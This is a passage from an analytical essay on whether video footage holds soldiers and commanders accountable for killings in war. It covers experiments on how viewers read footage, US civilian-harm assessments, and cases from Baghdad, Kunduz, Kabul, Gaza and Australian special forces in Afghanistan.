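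Police departments hold their own footage too, but many face city courts, local journalists and complaints boards. A military can refuse to release footage on the grounds that it would reveal a sensor's abilities or a unit's methods. This is sometimes true, but it is hard for outsiders to check. The commanders who control the footage may also have approved the strike, in which case they are reviewing their own decision. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that police officers give a first statement before they watch the video, so that they cannot fit their account to it. A headquarters that writes its first report while watching the video lacks this safeguard.

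With autonomous weapons and targeting software, important decisions come before the camera records anything. A police officer's camera is running while he decides whether to hit someone, but the captain who launches a loitering munition and the engineer who designed its software are unlikely to feel watched by the munition's camera. Only a decision log that someone reviews could have a similar effect on them.

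The police trials also count all uses of force, most of which may have been lawful. A fall in the total is welcome in a city, where officers can often talk to someone instead of using force. In war, fewer strikes could mean that officers are taking better care of civilians, or that they are avoiding decisions that might look bad on film. A military study would have to count wrongful strikes, missed threats and the checks officers made before approving each strike.

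An armed force could run such a study in training, where it knows which simulated targets are civilian. It could record every crew but tell a random half that an independent panel with the power to affect their careers will review their video and logs. It could also vary whether the panel learns the outcome of each strike or sees only the decision, which would test Prat's argument. For officers who are already on camera, the expectation of review is the part of the proposal that armed forces have yet to try. The automation bias experiments did not include it, and the police trials mostly left it unchanged.

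## How footage is read, in experiments and in official reviews

A panel that reviews strike footage can judge an officer fairly only if it can tell from the film what happened. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court treated this as easy. Victor Harris had fled from police who caught him speeding near Atlanta, and after about six minutes Officer Timothy Scott deliberately rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. Eight of the nine justices relied on video from the police cars and held that no reasonable juror could doubt that Harris's driving had endangered the public. The ninth watched the same video and thought it supported Harris. The court put the video on its website and invited people to judge for themselves.

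### One car chase, 1,350 viewers

For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman gave about 1,350 American adults a list of facts that both sides agreed on, then showed them video of the chase. 74% thought the danger justified ramming the car, but 45% thought the chase had not been worth the risk to the public.

Participants rated their agreement that the ramming was justified on a six-point scale. White participants averaged 4.55 and black participants 3.51, while Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people unconsciously interpret disputed facts in ways that suit their groups' values.

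The results support a weaker version of this claim. People with egalitarian values and people who favour hierarchy gave nearly the same answers about whether Harris had put the public at great risk of death (4.90 and 5.05). They disagreed more about whether the risk justified the ramming (4.14 and 4.73), which is partly a moral question that no video can settle. Participants' backgrounds and values together explained only about a tenth of the variation in answers about the ramming. No comparison group read the facts without watching the chase, so the study cannot show whether the video increased or reduced disagreement.

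Still, a quarter of the viewers rejected a conclusion that eight judges thought the video proved beyond dispute. Members of Congress later drew opposite conclusions from the video of a 2025 boat strike. A review panel of only officers might agree more easily, but perhaps only because its members share the crew's profession and outlook.

### Slow motion and camera angle

Reviewers can also replay a strike in slow motion. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance film of a murder and replays of violent collisions in American football. Slow motion could make viewers see an act as more intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, this happened even when viewers knew how much time had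 really passed. Bownds (2016), in *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, reported that in four more experiments with 2,737 people, watching at both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Slow motion may affect experts' judgements of intent less than other viewers'. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, had 80 elite English football officials judge 60 incidents at normal speed, at quarter speed or at both. The officials called the contact deliberate in 53.8% of judgements after slow motion and 56.3% after normal speed, not a significant difference. Slow motion made them harsher about the worst fouls and more lenient about moderate ones. Mather and Breivik noted that the earlier football experiment had used a single clip and non-expert viewers. But the evidence on experts is mixed, because referees in *The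 impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* tended to choose harsher penalties in slow motion.

Slow motion could mislead a strike review by making a farmer's movement look more like the deliberate planting of a bomb, or by making it seem that the crew had longer to notice a child. Football's rule-makers recommend slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging how forceful a foul was. A military panel could similarly use slow motion to identify an object and normal speed to judge what the crew could have noticed.

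The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments comparing film from a camera on a person's chest with film of the same event from a dashboard or a similar position. Viewers of the chest camera film thought the wearer had acted less intentionally, probably because they could see little of the wearer. The difference disappeared when the wearer's arms or feet were visible.

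In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois read a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then sped off and crashed. Some also watched a 70-second video.

| What participants saw | Average rating of the officer's intent | Would indict for assault | Would indict for aggravated battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73.4% | 75.9% |
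| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 70.6% | 60.3% |

Body-camera viewers were the least willing to indict the officer, even though they saw the officer's actions as more intentional than people who had only read the report did. Turner and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed.

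A drone's camera points at the target, so the officer whose decision is under review never appears in the footage. If Turner and colleagues are right about why the angle matters, viewers may underestimate how deliberate the officer's actions were. This is a guess, because the people in these films were police officers, criminals, athletes and actors, not officers directing a strike.

### What a drone's camera misses

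A drone operator has to choose between detail and a wide view. If a camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel covers about 8 centimetres, and a person half a metre across the shoulders fills about six pixels. If the operator zooms out to 400 metres to look for bystanders, the same person fills fewer than two. An infrared camera works at night because it detects differences in heat, but it does not show the colour of clothing or a vehicle, and a person may be hard to distinguish from ground of a similar temperature. Neither an ordinary camera nor an infrared one can show what is under a roof, and a drone far overhead cannot record a conversation in the street.

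*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times investigation (Khan, 2021), found these limits in the military's own files on Iraq and Syria. In June 2016 an air strike on an Islamic State fighter riding a motorcycle near Mosul University also killed five civilians and wounded four. One of the dead was at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin, another was under the awning of an ice cream shop, and two were sitting in a car. The military reported only two injured civilians, both visible in the video before the strike.

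In more than half of cases where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. A wider view might have prevented some of these deaths. For example, before a 2017 strike on a funeral in Mosul, the crews of two surveillance aircraft both zoomed in on the target.

The choice of when to film also matters. Before some strikes, analysts scanned for civilians for as little as 11 seconds. An analyst who captured strike video told Khan that superior officers would often have the cameras pointed elsewhere when "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target". The analyst was anonymous, so it is hard to know how common this was, but footage recorded on those orders would mislead viewers even though it was genuine.

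Sometimes the camera captured civilians and the people watching missed them. In February 2017, an air-support coordinator in Mosul was looking for a dark, armoured car bomb and chose a family's station wagon. Five people near the car were visible in the video, but nobody mentioned them in the chat messages before the strike. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike team saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts who later watched 17 minutes of grainy film on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

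Khan attributed many such mistakes to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. Reviewers who started with a different question found the mistakes in the same footage. That is a good reason to keep strike footage and have somebody outside the strike team watch it.

### Fabricated video, and what a signature proves

A reviewer also has to know whether a video is real. By 2026, anyone could use software to generate a convincing short clip from a written description, and a grainy, silent aerial view is probably easier to fake than a person talking. Someone can also mislead a reviewer with real footage by trimming it or labeling an old explosion as a new one.

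Provenance checks help with some of this. A camera can compute a fingerprint of its video, like the fingerprints in a tamper-evident decision log, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the camera signed it. C2PA, an open industry standard, combines such signatures with a history of later edits.

A valid signature shows which key signed the file, but not whether the caption is true, what happened before the recording began, or whether the camera was pointing at a real scene rather than a screen showing a fake. A missing signature proves very little, because many phones do not sign their videos and many websites remove the signatures. If a military holds the keys to its own cameras, it should also send each file's fingerprint to an outside office, as with a decision log, before anyone knows whether the footage will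 be embarrassing.

To check an unsigned bystander video, investigators have to compare its buildings and shadows with satellite images, look for other films of the same blast, and talk to witnesses. They should not reject a video just because an enemy published it. In January 2017 the Islamic State's media agency filmed rescuers carrying limp bodies out of houses in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul after a strike. The US military judged the reports of civilian deaths not credible, partly because its own 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage showed no civilian casualties. Khan interviewed survivors and found that the strike had killed 16 civilians. The Pentagon accepted this in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the newspaper.

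### How missing evidence became a finding of no harm

The Zerai file was one of 1,311, out of at least 2,866, that the New York Times obtained through information requests and lawsuits. Each file assessed a report of civilian harm from an air strike in Iraq or Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military called a report credible if it was more likely than not that the strike had killed or injured civilians. It judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, about one in six.

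Most of the reports never reached a video review. Staff first looked for a strike that matched the time and place. More than half of the reports judged not credible failed at this stage, because staff found no matching strike or too many possible ones. Khan found that the strike logs were often incomplete or wrong, and that the military often knew this. About a quarter failed because they lacked details such as a specific location.

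When staff did look at video, it was often the decisive evidence. They visited the site of a strike in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Many clips lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show rescuers bringing people out of the rubble, especially since rescuers often waited for fear of a second strike. Some cases had no footage because equipment had failed, no aircraft had been filming, or the unit had failed to keep the recording the rules required. Staff used the lack of footage as a reason to reject the report.

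A short calculation shows what is wrong with that. Suppose the other evidence gives a 60% chance that a strike killed civilians, and that a brief clip would show their bodies only 20% of the time if it had. If the clip shows no bodies, the chance that civilians died becomes

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 55%.

The report is still more likely true than false, so it should count as credible. A long, clear recording that would show the bodies 90% of the time, but shows none, would lower the chance that the report is true to 13%. If no aircraft was filming, the chance stays at 60%. If the unit lost a recording it was supposed to keep, a reviewer has some reason to be more suspicious.

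Staff also used video to discredit witnesses over details. One witness correctly said that three bombs had hit an electricity substation in Mosul in April 2015, but added that the third came a quarter of an hour after the second and did not explode. The military rejected the claim because its imagery and strike report did not match these details. It reversed that decision after the newspaper visited the site and reported at least 18 civilian deaths.

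None of the files recorded any wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases. A military spokesman replied that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline, and that investigators may be unable to visit hostile territory. Both points are fair, but the command that approved a strike often examined it too, so it was deciding whether its own mistakes were honest. The newspaper did not choose the sites it visited at random, so its findings can't be used to estimate what share of the rejected reports were true.

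### What commanders choose to investigate

US forces had sometimes done much better. In June 2008 an American soldier in eastern Afghanistan shot and killed Naiz Mohamed, who was digging beside a road with his son. The soldier's company commander had ordered the shooting because he thought the two were planting a bomb. No journalist or campaign group took notice, but a senior commander ordered an investigation. It lasted 40 days, filled more than 92 pages and established that Mohamed had been repairing an irrigation trench. A reviewing commander criticised the decision to shoot him.

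*In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes a study of more than 220 US military investigations. Commanders can mostly decide for themselves whether to investigate a civilian death, unless they suspect a war crime. Officers told the researchers that investigations maintain discipline and help prevent further mistakes, but also that soldiers resent them and hear the word "investigation" as a threat. Mahanty concluded that a commander's orders matter less than whether the unit regards examining its own mistakes as normal.

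That attitude affects what investigators hear about. In a 2006 survey of US personnel in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. Investigating officers sometimes suspected that a unit had falsified its first report. Task & Purpose quoted a person who had pressed for an inquiry into a March 2019 air strike in Syria as saying that leaders ignored every reminder. The military eventually found that the strike had killed at least four civilians and very probably more.

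In 2014 the military introduced a shorter assessment to handle the growing number of reports from Iraq and Syria. This made staff less likely to ignore a report completely, but they also had less contact with survivors. The Intercept (2020) reported that 16% of 228 investigations from 2002 to 2015 had included a site inspection, a much higher share than in Khan's files, partly because the earlier wars put more American troops on the ground. But investigators in Mahanty's study interviewed civilians in only one case in five, even when troops could easily have reached them.

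RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) described fairly junior officers who learned to do the assessments on the job, with little guidance on how far to pursue a claim or what to do with conflicting evidence. Each command kept its data in separate spreadsheets, so reviewers struggled to find the best information.

### The programme to fix this, and the cuts

In August 2022, a year after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family, the Pentagon published a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, standard procedures for assessments and a shared data system to replace scattered records. Special operations forces also developed training on cognitive bias, which might have helped the analysts in the Kabul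 strike avoid mistaking the family's car for a bomb.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. None was fully met on time. That month, senior officials proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the centre. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the data system, which was due to start work in October 2025, and many of the specialist staff had left.

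The Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. The cuts were one problem, but hiring had also been slow from the start, and the programme's steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, and the Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties.

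Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025, and all of them wanted to keep the programme intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). On the day the Inspector General's report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on civilian sites, The Intercept (2026) reported. The missing data system was meant to combine some of the information needed to check such reports.

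A careful review can find deaths that the military missed earlier. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes a new review of an April 2018 air strike in Somalia, which the military had already admitted killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied more information, staff re-examined the strike footage with new methods and carried out more interviews. They found that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. This was possible because somebody had kept the footage for seven years and people outside the military continued to ask about the strike.

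The same report covers three strikes in Yemen in 2025, which staff assessed without visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses because the area was contested. For one strike, near Saada, the report's table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, while its text lists 47 dead and 68 injured. The reported total of 153 civilians killed in 2025 relies on the table's figure and would be 132 if the text is correct.

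The Intercept (2026) also reported in July that the centre had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Software could help match reports to strikes, the step at which many claims failed, but it would repeat the same mistakes faster if the strike logs were still wrong or the footage was gone. Rose and Allam reported that by August the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

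## Cases in which the killing was filmed

The footage in Khan's files stayed inside the military for years. A few filmed killings have become much better known, so we can compare what happened to the people involved.

| Case | Who filmed it and who held the film | How it came out | The first official account | Consequences, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad, 2007 | US Army helicopter; the Army | Leak, 2010 | Film undermined part of it | Nobody punished for the attack; the leaker went to prison |
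| Kunduz tankers, 2009 | US jets; US and German forces | Newspaper, 2009 | Collapsed, mainly because of a secret report | Colonel cleared and promoted; top general and a minister lost their posts |
| Helmand, 2011 | Marine's helmet camera; a private laptop | Police search, 2012 | Film contradicted it | Sergeant convicted; no officer charged |
| Uruzgan, 2012 | Soldier's helmet camera | Television, 2020 | Film appeared to contradict it | Trooper charged with murder; trial pending |
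| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | US gunship; the US military | Redacted report without the video, 2016 | Investigators corrected it | 16 people disciplined, including a general; no charges |
| Hebron, 2016 | Palestinian volunteer; a human rights group | Published the same day | Film contradicted it | Sergeant convicted; no officer tried |
| Baghuz, 2019 | US drones; the US military | Newspaper described it, 2021 | Film cast doubt on it | Nobody punished |
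| Kabul, 2021 | US drones; the US military | Lawsuit, 2022 | Had already collapsed | Nobody punished |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Israeli drone; the Israeli military | Army showed parts to reporters | Film fitted the claim of a mistake | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded; no criminal investigation |
| Rafah medics, 2025 | Victim's phone; found with his body | Newspaper, two weeks later | Film contradicted it | Deputy battalion commander dismissed, brigade commander reprimanded; criminal investigation opened in 2026 |

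### The Baghdad helicopter video

On 12 July 2007, two US Army Apache helicopters attacked a group of men in a street in eastern Baghdad. They killed about a dozen people, including Namir Noor-Eldeen, a photographer for the news agency Reuters, and his colleague Saeed Chmagh. The crew had mistaken Noor-Eldeen's camera for a grenade launcher. When a van stopped to pick up the wounded Chmagh, the crew asked for permission to fire again and received it. The second attack killed Chmagh and the van's driver and wounded two children inside.

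A military spokesman said there was no question that the troops had been fighting a hostile force. An Army investigation cleared the crews that summer, partly because soldiers had found weapons near the bodies. The Army showed Reuters editors a few minutes of the video but would not give the agency a copy. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, passed it to WikiLeaks, which published it in April 2010.

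The video supports part of the Army's account, because some of the men in the first group seem to be carrying weapons. WikiLeaks also released a shorter version, *Collateral Murder*, with captions that marked the journalists but not the men who seemed armed. The attack on the van is much harder to describe as a fight, because the people who got out of it were unarmed and carrying a casualty.

The military did not reopen the case. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, said watching the video was like seeing the war "through a soda straw". A court martial sentenced Manning to 35 years for leaking the video and hundreds of thousands of documents, and she served about seven. The Army's investigators had already seen the video in 2007, so its release almost three years after they closed the case gave them no new evidence and could only put pressure on them.

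### The colonel at Kunduz

In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river in northern Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded a nearby German base, feared the fighters would use the tankers as bombs. An informant repeatedly said by phone that everybody at the sandbank was an insurgent. Klein also had infrared video from two American jets, but it showed people only as dots. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd to scatter it. Klein refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers. Villagers had come to collect free fuel, and Germany later made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured.

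The defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said at first that the strike had killed only Taliban fighters. In November the newspaper *Bild* published the jets' video and revealed that the ministry had withheld a military police report pointing to civilian deaths. The armed forces' top general and a senior official lost their posts over what the ministry had withheld, rather than over the decision to bomb. Jung, who had moved to another ministry, resigned for the same reason.

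German federal prosecutors closed the criminal case against Klein in April 2010. They accepted that he had believed there were no civilians at the sandbank, so he lacked the intent the law required. The army also dropped its disciplinary inquiry and later promoted him to brigadier general.

Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged 8 and 12 were killed in a strike in Afghanistan, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated it properly. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber held that Germany had a duty to investigate, but ruled unanimously that it had done enough. The recorded radio traffic and infrared video helped Germany because they supported Klein's account of what he had believed, and investigators had secured them immediately, so nobody could have tampered with them.

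A good record of an officer's decision can therefore clear the officer. Klein refused the low pass, which would have given any civilians a chance to run, and his refusal is evidence against him. But prosecutors had to prove intent, and the refusal could show carelessness at most. A disciplinary board could have given it more weight.

### Two sergeants

In September 2011, a British Royal Marine's helmet camera recorded his patrol leader, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, killing a prisoner in Helmand. The patrol had found the man, an insurgent, after a helicopter badly wounded him. In the recording, Blackman has his men move the prisoner out of view of a surveillance camera on a balloon, then shoots him in the chest. He tells the others to keep quiet, adding, "I just broke the Geneva Convention." He then reports that the man died of his earlier wounds.

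Civilian police found the film a year later on a marine's laptop while investigating something else. No military review had found it. A court martial in 2013 convicted Blackman of murder and acquitted two other marines. Prosecutors charged no officers. In 2017 an appeal court reduced Blackman's conviction to manslaughter because he had been suffering from a mental disorder, and he left prison that April.

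Blackman's patrol knew about the official camera, which affected where they killed the prisoner but did not stop them from killing him. They ignored the helmet camera, presumably because they trusted the man wearing it. This is a single incident, but it fits the finding from the police trials that a camera does little to restrain people who control the recording.

In Hebron in March 2016, Sergeant Elor Azaria, an Israeli army medic, shot Abdel Fattah al-Sharif in the head. Al-Sharif had taken part in stabbing a soldier about eleven minutes earlier and was lying wounded in the road. Imad Abu Shamsiya, a volunteer with the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, filmed the shooting, and B'Tselem published the video that day. Azaria said he had feared that al-Sharif was wearing a bomb. The judges could see on the film that the soldiers nearby were not behaving as if they thought he was, and Azaria's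 company commander testified against him. A military court convicted Azaria of manslaughter and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The army's chief of staff cut the sentence to 14 months, and Azaria served nine.

The army says its inquiry began before B'Tselem published the video. If so, the video did not start the case, though it would have made the case very hard to drop.

### American air strikes that the military reviewed itself

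In October 2015 an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building a few hundred metres away. An equipment failure had cut the aircraft's video link to headquarters. The crew reported its target's coordinates about a minute before firing. The coordinates matched the hospital's entry on headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed.

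Early statements described possible damage to a medical facility near the target. The military's investigation found that the crew had aimed at the hospital itself, believing it was the intended target. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties from retraining to removal from command. It ruled out war crimes charges because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The Pentagon published a redacted report without the gunship's video. The inquiry reached further up the chain of command than most, and the radioed coordinates helped extend it beyond the crew as much as any images did.

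In March 2019, an American jet bombed a crowd beside a river at Baghuz, the last pocket of Syria held by the Islamic State, while staff at an air operations centre in Qatar watched on a high-definition drone feed. The special operations unit that had called in the jet was relying on a drone with a poorer picture, and it justified the strike as self-defence. Human Rights Watch credited the New York Times with revealing the attack to the public in 2021, but an Air Force lawyer had reported a possible war crime almost immediately. The video had alerted somebody inside the military, as supporters of recording would hope, but his superiors let the matter drop. The review that followed the newspaper's report criticised the unit's record-keeping but found no violation of the law of war, and nobody was punished.

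On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport. On 29 August, military drone crews followed a white Toyota in the city for eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Defense Department releases footage of botched Afghan strike*, officials said a second explosion proved there had been explosives in the car, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike". On 10 September the New York Times published a reconstruction that used security-camera film from Ahmadi's workplace. A week later the Pentagon admitted it had killed ten civilians.

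The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of law, and the Pentagon announced on 13 December that it would not punish anyone. Human Rights Watch argued that the known facts did not justify ruling out criminal recklessness or negligence. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement, because the Pentagon had released a fact sheet instead of Said's full report.

The drone video came out on 19 January 2022, after the New York Times sued for it. By then the Pentagon had already admitted the mistake and decided against punishment, so the release cannot have influenced either decision. The workplace film, however, probably helped force the admission. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Ahmadi's relatives and employer, said on the day of the release that the United States had paid no compensation (ACLU, 2022).

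*US military releases videos of August drone strike* (Liebermann and Kaufman) describes three clips. In the longest, the car reverses into a parking spot while at least two or three people move around it. A caption shows that the crew has switched on the laser that guides the missile, and 33 seconds later the car disappears in a fireball. The crew was looking for a bomber, and Said had told reporters that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer had to be looking for the child to notice.

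### World Central Kitchen and the Rafah medics

On 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The army soon admitted a mistake. It said the operators had taken a passenger's bag for a rifle and that the charity's logos did not show up on the drone's camera at night. Within four days, it dismissed two officers, a major and a colonel, and reprimanded three commanders, including the general in charge of the southern front.

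The army acted without a leak or a lawsuit, and it showed reporters some of the drone film. Six of the dead were foreigners from countries friendly to Israel, and their governments' demands for answers may have mattered more than the film.

On 23 March 2025, Israeli troops fired on ambulances and a fire engine in Rafah, in southern Gaza. They killed 15 medics and other emergency workers and buried them in the sand with their crushed vehicles. The army said the vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. Rifaat Radwan, one of the paramedics killed, had been filming on his phone, which searchers found with his body. His video, which the New York Times published about two weeks after the attack, showed clearly marked vehicles with their lights on.

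The army then withdrew its claim about the lights. On 20 April it dismissed the deputy battalion commander who had led the troops on the ground, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report, and reprimanded a brigade commander. Radwan's video had this effect, unlike the Baghdad and Kabul releases, because it came out while the army was still investigating and contradicted a specific claim.

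Military prosecutors announced on 19 August 2026 that they had ordered a criminal investigation of the Rafah attack and closed the World Central Kitchen file (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026, *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings*). They also closed two files on attacks that killed Doctors Without Borders staff. The second criminal investigation they ordered is into the death of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old who died in a car with her relatives after pleading for help by phone. The Palestinian Red Crescent recorded the call.

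Both killings that prosecutors chose to pursue had therefore left a recording made on the victims' side. That may be a coincidence, since there were only five cases and they differed in many ways. Recordings do not always lead even to a decision. Frankel and Magdy (2026) noted in *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* that the army's statement did not mention its August 2025 strikes on a hospital in southern Gaza, which killed five journalists. A television channel was broadcasting live when the second strike hit. In the opinion article *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, Owen (2026) called the few investigations of famous cases a smokescreen and said that Israel had convicted only two soldiers for harming Palestinians since October 2023.

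### Helmet cameras in Australia

Australia has gone further than most countries towards making soldiers wear cameras, because of what its special forces did in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, led an inquiry for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. The inquiry found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people.

IGADF (2021) describes a system of written reports that had stopped working. Soldiers gave false accounts of killings, and staff officers wrote them up in stock phrases that suggested the patrol had followed the rules. The staff officers did not always know the accounts were false. Commanders were reluctant to question men who risked their lives outside the base, and officers who examined Afghan complaints tended to look for evidence against the complaints.

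Some soldiers had also taken their own helmet cameras on operations, and the footage exposed at least one apparent war crime. The inquiry recommended requiring special forces to wear official cameras. It thought this, perhaps more than any other single measure, would provide assurance that soldiers were using force lawfully.

The best-known helmet-camera film concerns Dad Mohammad, an Afghan man who died in a wheat field in Uruzgan in May 2012. The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, showed it in 2020. Knapton-Lonsdale and Taucher wrote in *The first Australian war crimes case in 30 years* that it allegedly shows a special forces soldier, Oliver Schulz, aiming his gun at Mohammad. Prosecutors say Schulz shot him three times as he lay on his back. Bolza wrote in *Special Air Service Regiment trooper Oliver Jordan Schulz* that Schulz messaged a fellow soldier the next day, "Got to love hunting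 season."

Police charged Schulz with murder in 2023, and a magistrate sent the case to trial in August 2025, according to *Former SAS trooper to be first Australian soldier to face war crime* (Rubinsztein-Dunlop, 2025). Schulz pleaded not guilty that October. The trial is unlikely to begin before 2027, partly because secrecy rules had kept prosecutors and defence lawyers from seeing much of the evidence, according to *Australian Accused of Afghanistan War Crime Pleads Not Guilty* (2025). The case will therefore probably take at least 15 years to reach a jury, even though the shooting was filmed.

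Prosecutors can also bring such a case without film. In April 2026 police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated soldier, and charged him over the deaths of five unarmed detainees. The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026) reported that he denies murdering anyone. The allegations became public mainly through other soldiers' testimony.

The inquiry said the crimes were "conceived, committed, continued, and concealed at patrol commander level", which in these units usually meant a sergeant or corporal. It found no credible information that any commander above that level had known about the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them. But the embellished reports had kept those commanders from learning things they might otherwise have had to act on. The inquiry assigned them "moral command responsibility", which carries no criminal penalty.

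Little happened to anybody else. The army began proceedings to remove 17 members but removed none, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Program Closure Report 2023-24* (2024). Some left for other reasons, such as ill health. The defence minister wrote to commanders about whether they could keep their medals, but said privacy law prevented him from disclosing his decisions, according to Defence Connect's *Letters in the mail*.

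The cameras have also been slow to arrive. By late 2023 the recommendation had led to a "pathway" for introducing them, starting with operations inside Australia. The equipment still needed certification and its users needed training. The department nevertheless rated the benefit as "moderate" and closed the recommendation. By September 2024 the government had closed 139 of the 143 recommendations, including this one.

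Some soldiers and veterans objected to the plan. SOFX's *Body Cameras Spark Controversy in Australian Special Forces* (2023) summarised the complaints, including those of Andrew Hastie, a member of parliament who had served in the special forces. Critics said cameras would make soldiers hesitate in combat and damage trust within the ranks, and that the remedy was better command. General Angus Campbell, then head of the defence force, supported cameras as a tool for learning and record-keeping.

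The worry about hesitation is reasonable, and nobody has tested it in combat. The inquiry cited police experience as proof that cameras work, but the larger police trials do not show that cameras reliably reduce the use of force. The argument about trust is weaker, because commanders in Afghanistan trusted their patrols too much. The critics are right that a camera cannot replace a commander who asks questions, but the commander could ask about what the film shows.

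### Whether footage reaches the officers

In these ten cases, prosecutors have charged nobody above the rank of sergeant over a killing. Blackman and Azaria were sergeants and Schulz was a trooper, and none of their superiors faced charges. The Rafah investigation could still lead to charges against someone of higher rank.

Lesser penalties followed a different pattern. After the hospital strike and the two attacks in Gaza, armies dismissed or reprimanded officers, in two cases as high as general. The crews who fired in Baghdad, Baghuz and Kabul went unpunished, as did their commanders.

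The kind of killing explains more of the difference between these cases. In Helmand, Hebron and Uruzgan, a camera filmed a soldier shooting a man on the ground at close range. Such film can show most of what a prosecutor needs to prove, including who fired and whether the victim was a threat. Blackman even stated his guilt on film. After an air strike, the dispute is usually about what the crew and its commanders believed, which film of the target rarely settles. Command responsibility does not solve this problem, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

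Sergeants and troopers are much more likely than colonels to shoot prisoners, and colonels are more likely to approve air strikes. Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of rank from the effect of the kind of killing. Cases of colonels who shot prisoners on camera would help, but the table has none.

The position of the camera also limits what video shows about officers' decisions. A helmet camera films the patrol but not the briefing before it, and a drone films the target but not the headquarters. Investigators learned most about these decisions when they had other records, such as the radio traffic from Klein's command post and the coordinates that the gunship crew sent to headquarters.

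Officers were also vulnerable when they, or people under them, had given a false account. In Germany, the top general and the minister lost their posts over a withheld report. In Gaza, the deputy battalion commander lost his partly because of an inaccurate report. Anybody can use film to check a claim that the ambulances had no lights, but it is much harder to use film to show that a commander should have waited another ten minutes.

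### The killings that left no film

These cases are well known because footage surfaced or somebody described it, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. In seven of the ten, somebody in the military lost a post, received a penalty or faced a charge over the killing or the way it was reported. None of Khan's 1,311 files recorded any discipline. Publicity may have made punishment more likely, but journalists also pursue the worst killings, which might have led to punishment anyway.

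Australia's Brereton inquiry gives a rough idea of how much film misses. It identified 23 incidents of unlawful killing or mistreatment, and credited private cameras with exposing at least one apparent war crime. If cameras exposed only one, that is about 4% of the incidents, even though some soldiers were keen to film themselves. The inquiry had to find most of the others by persuading soldiers to talk.

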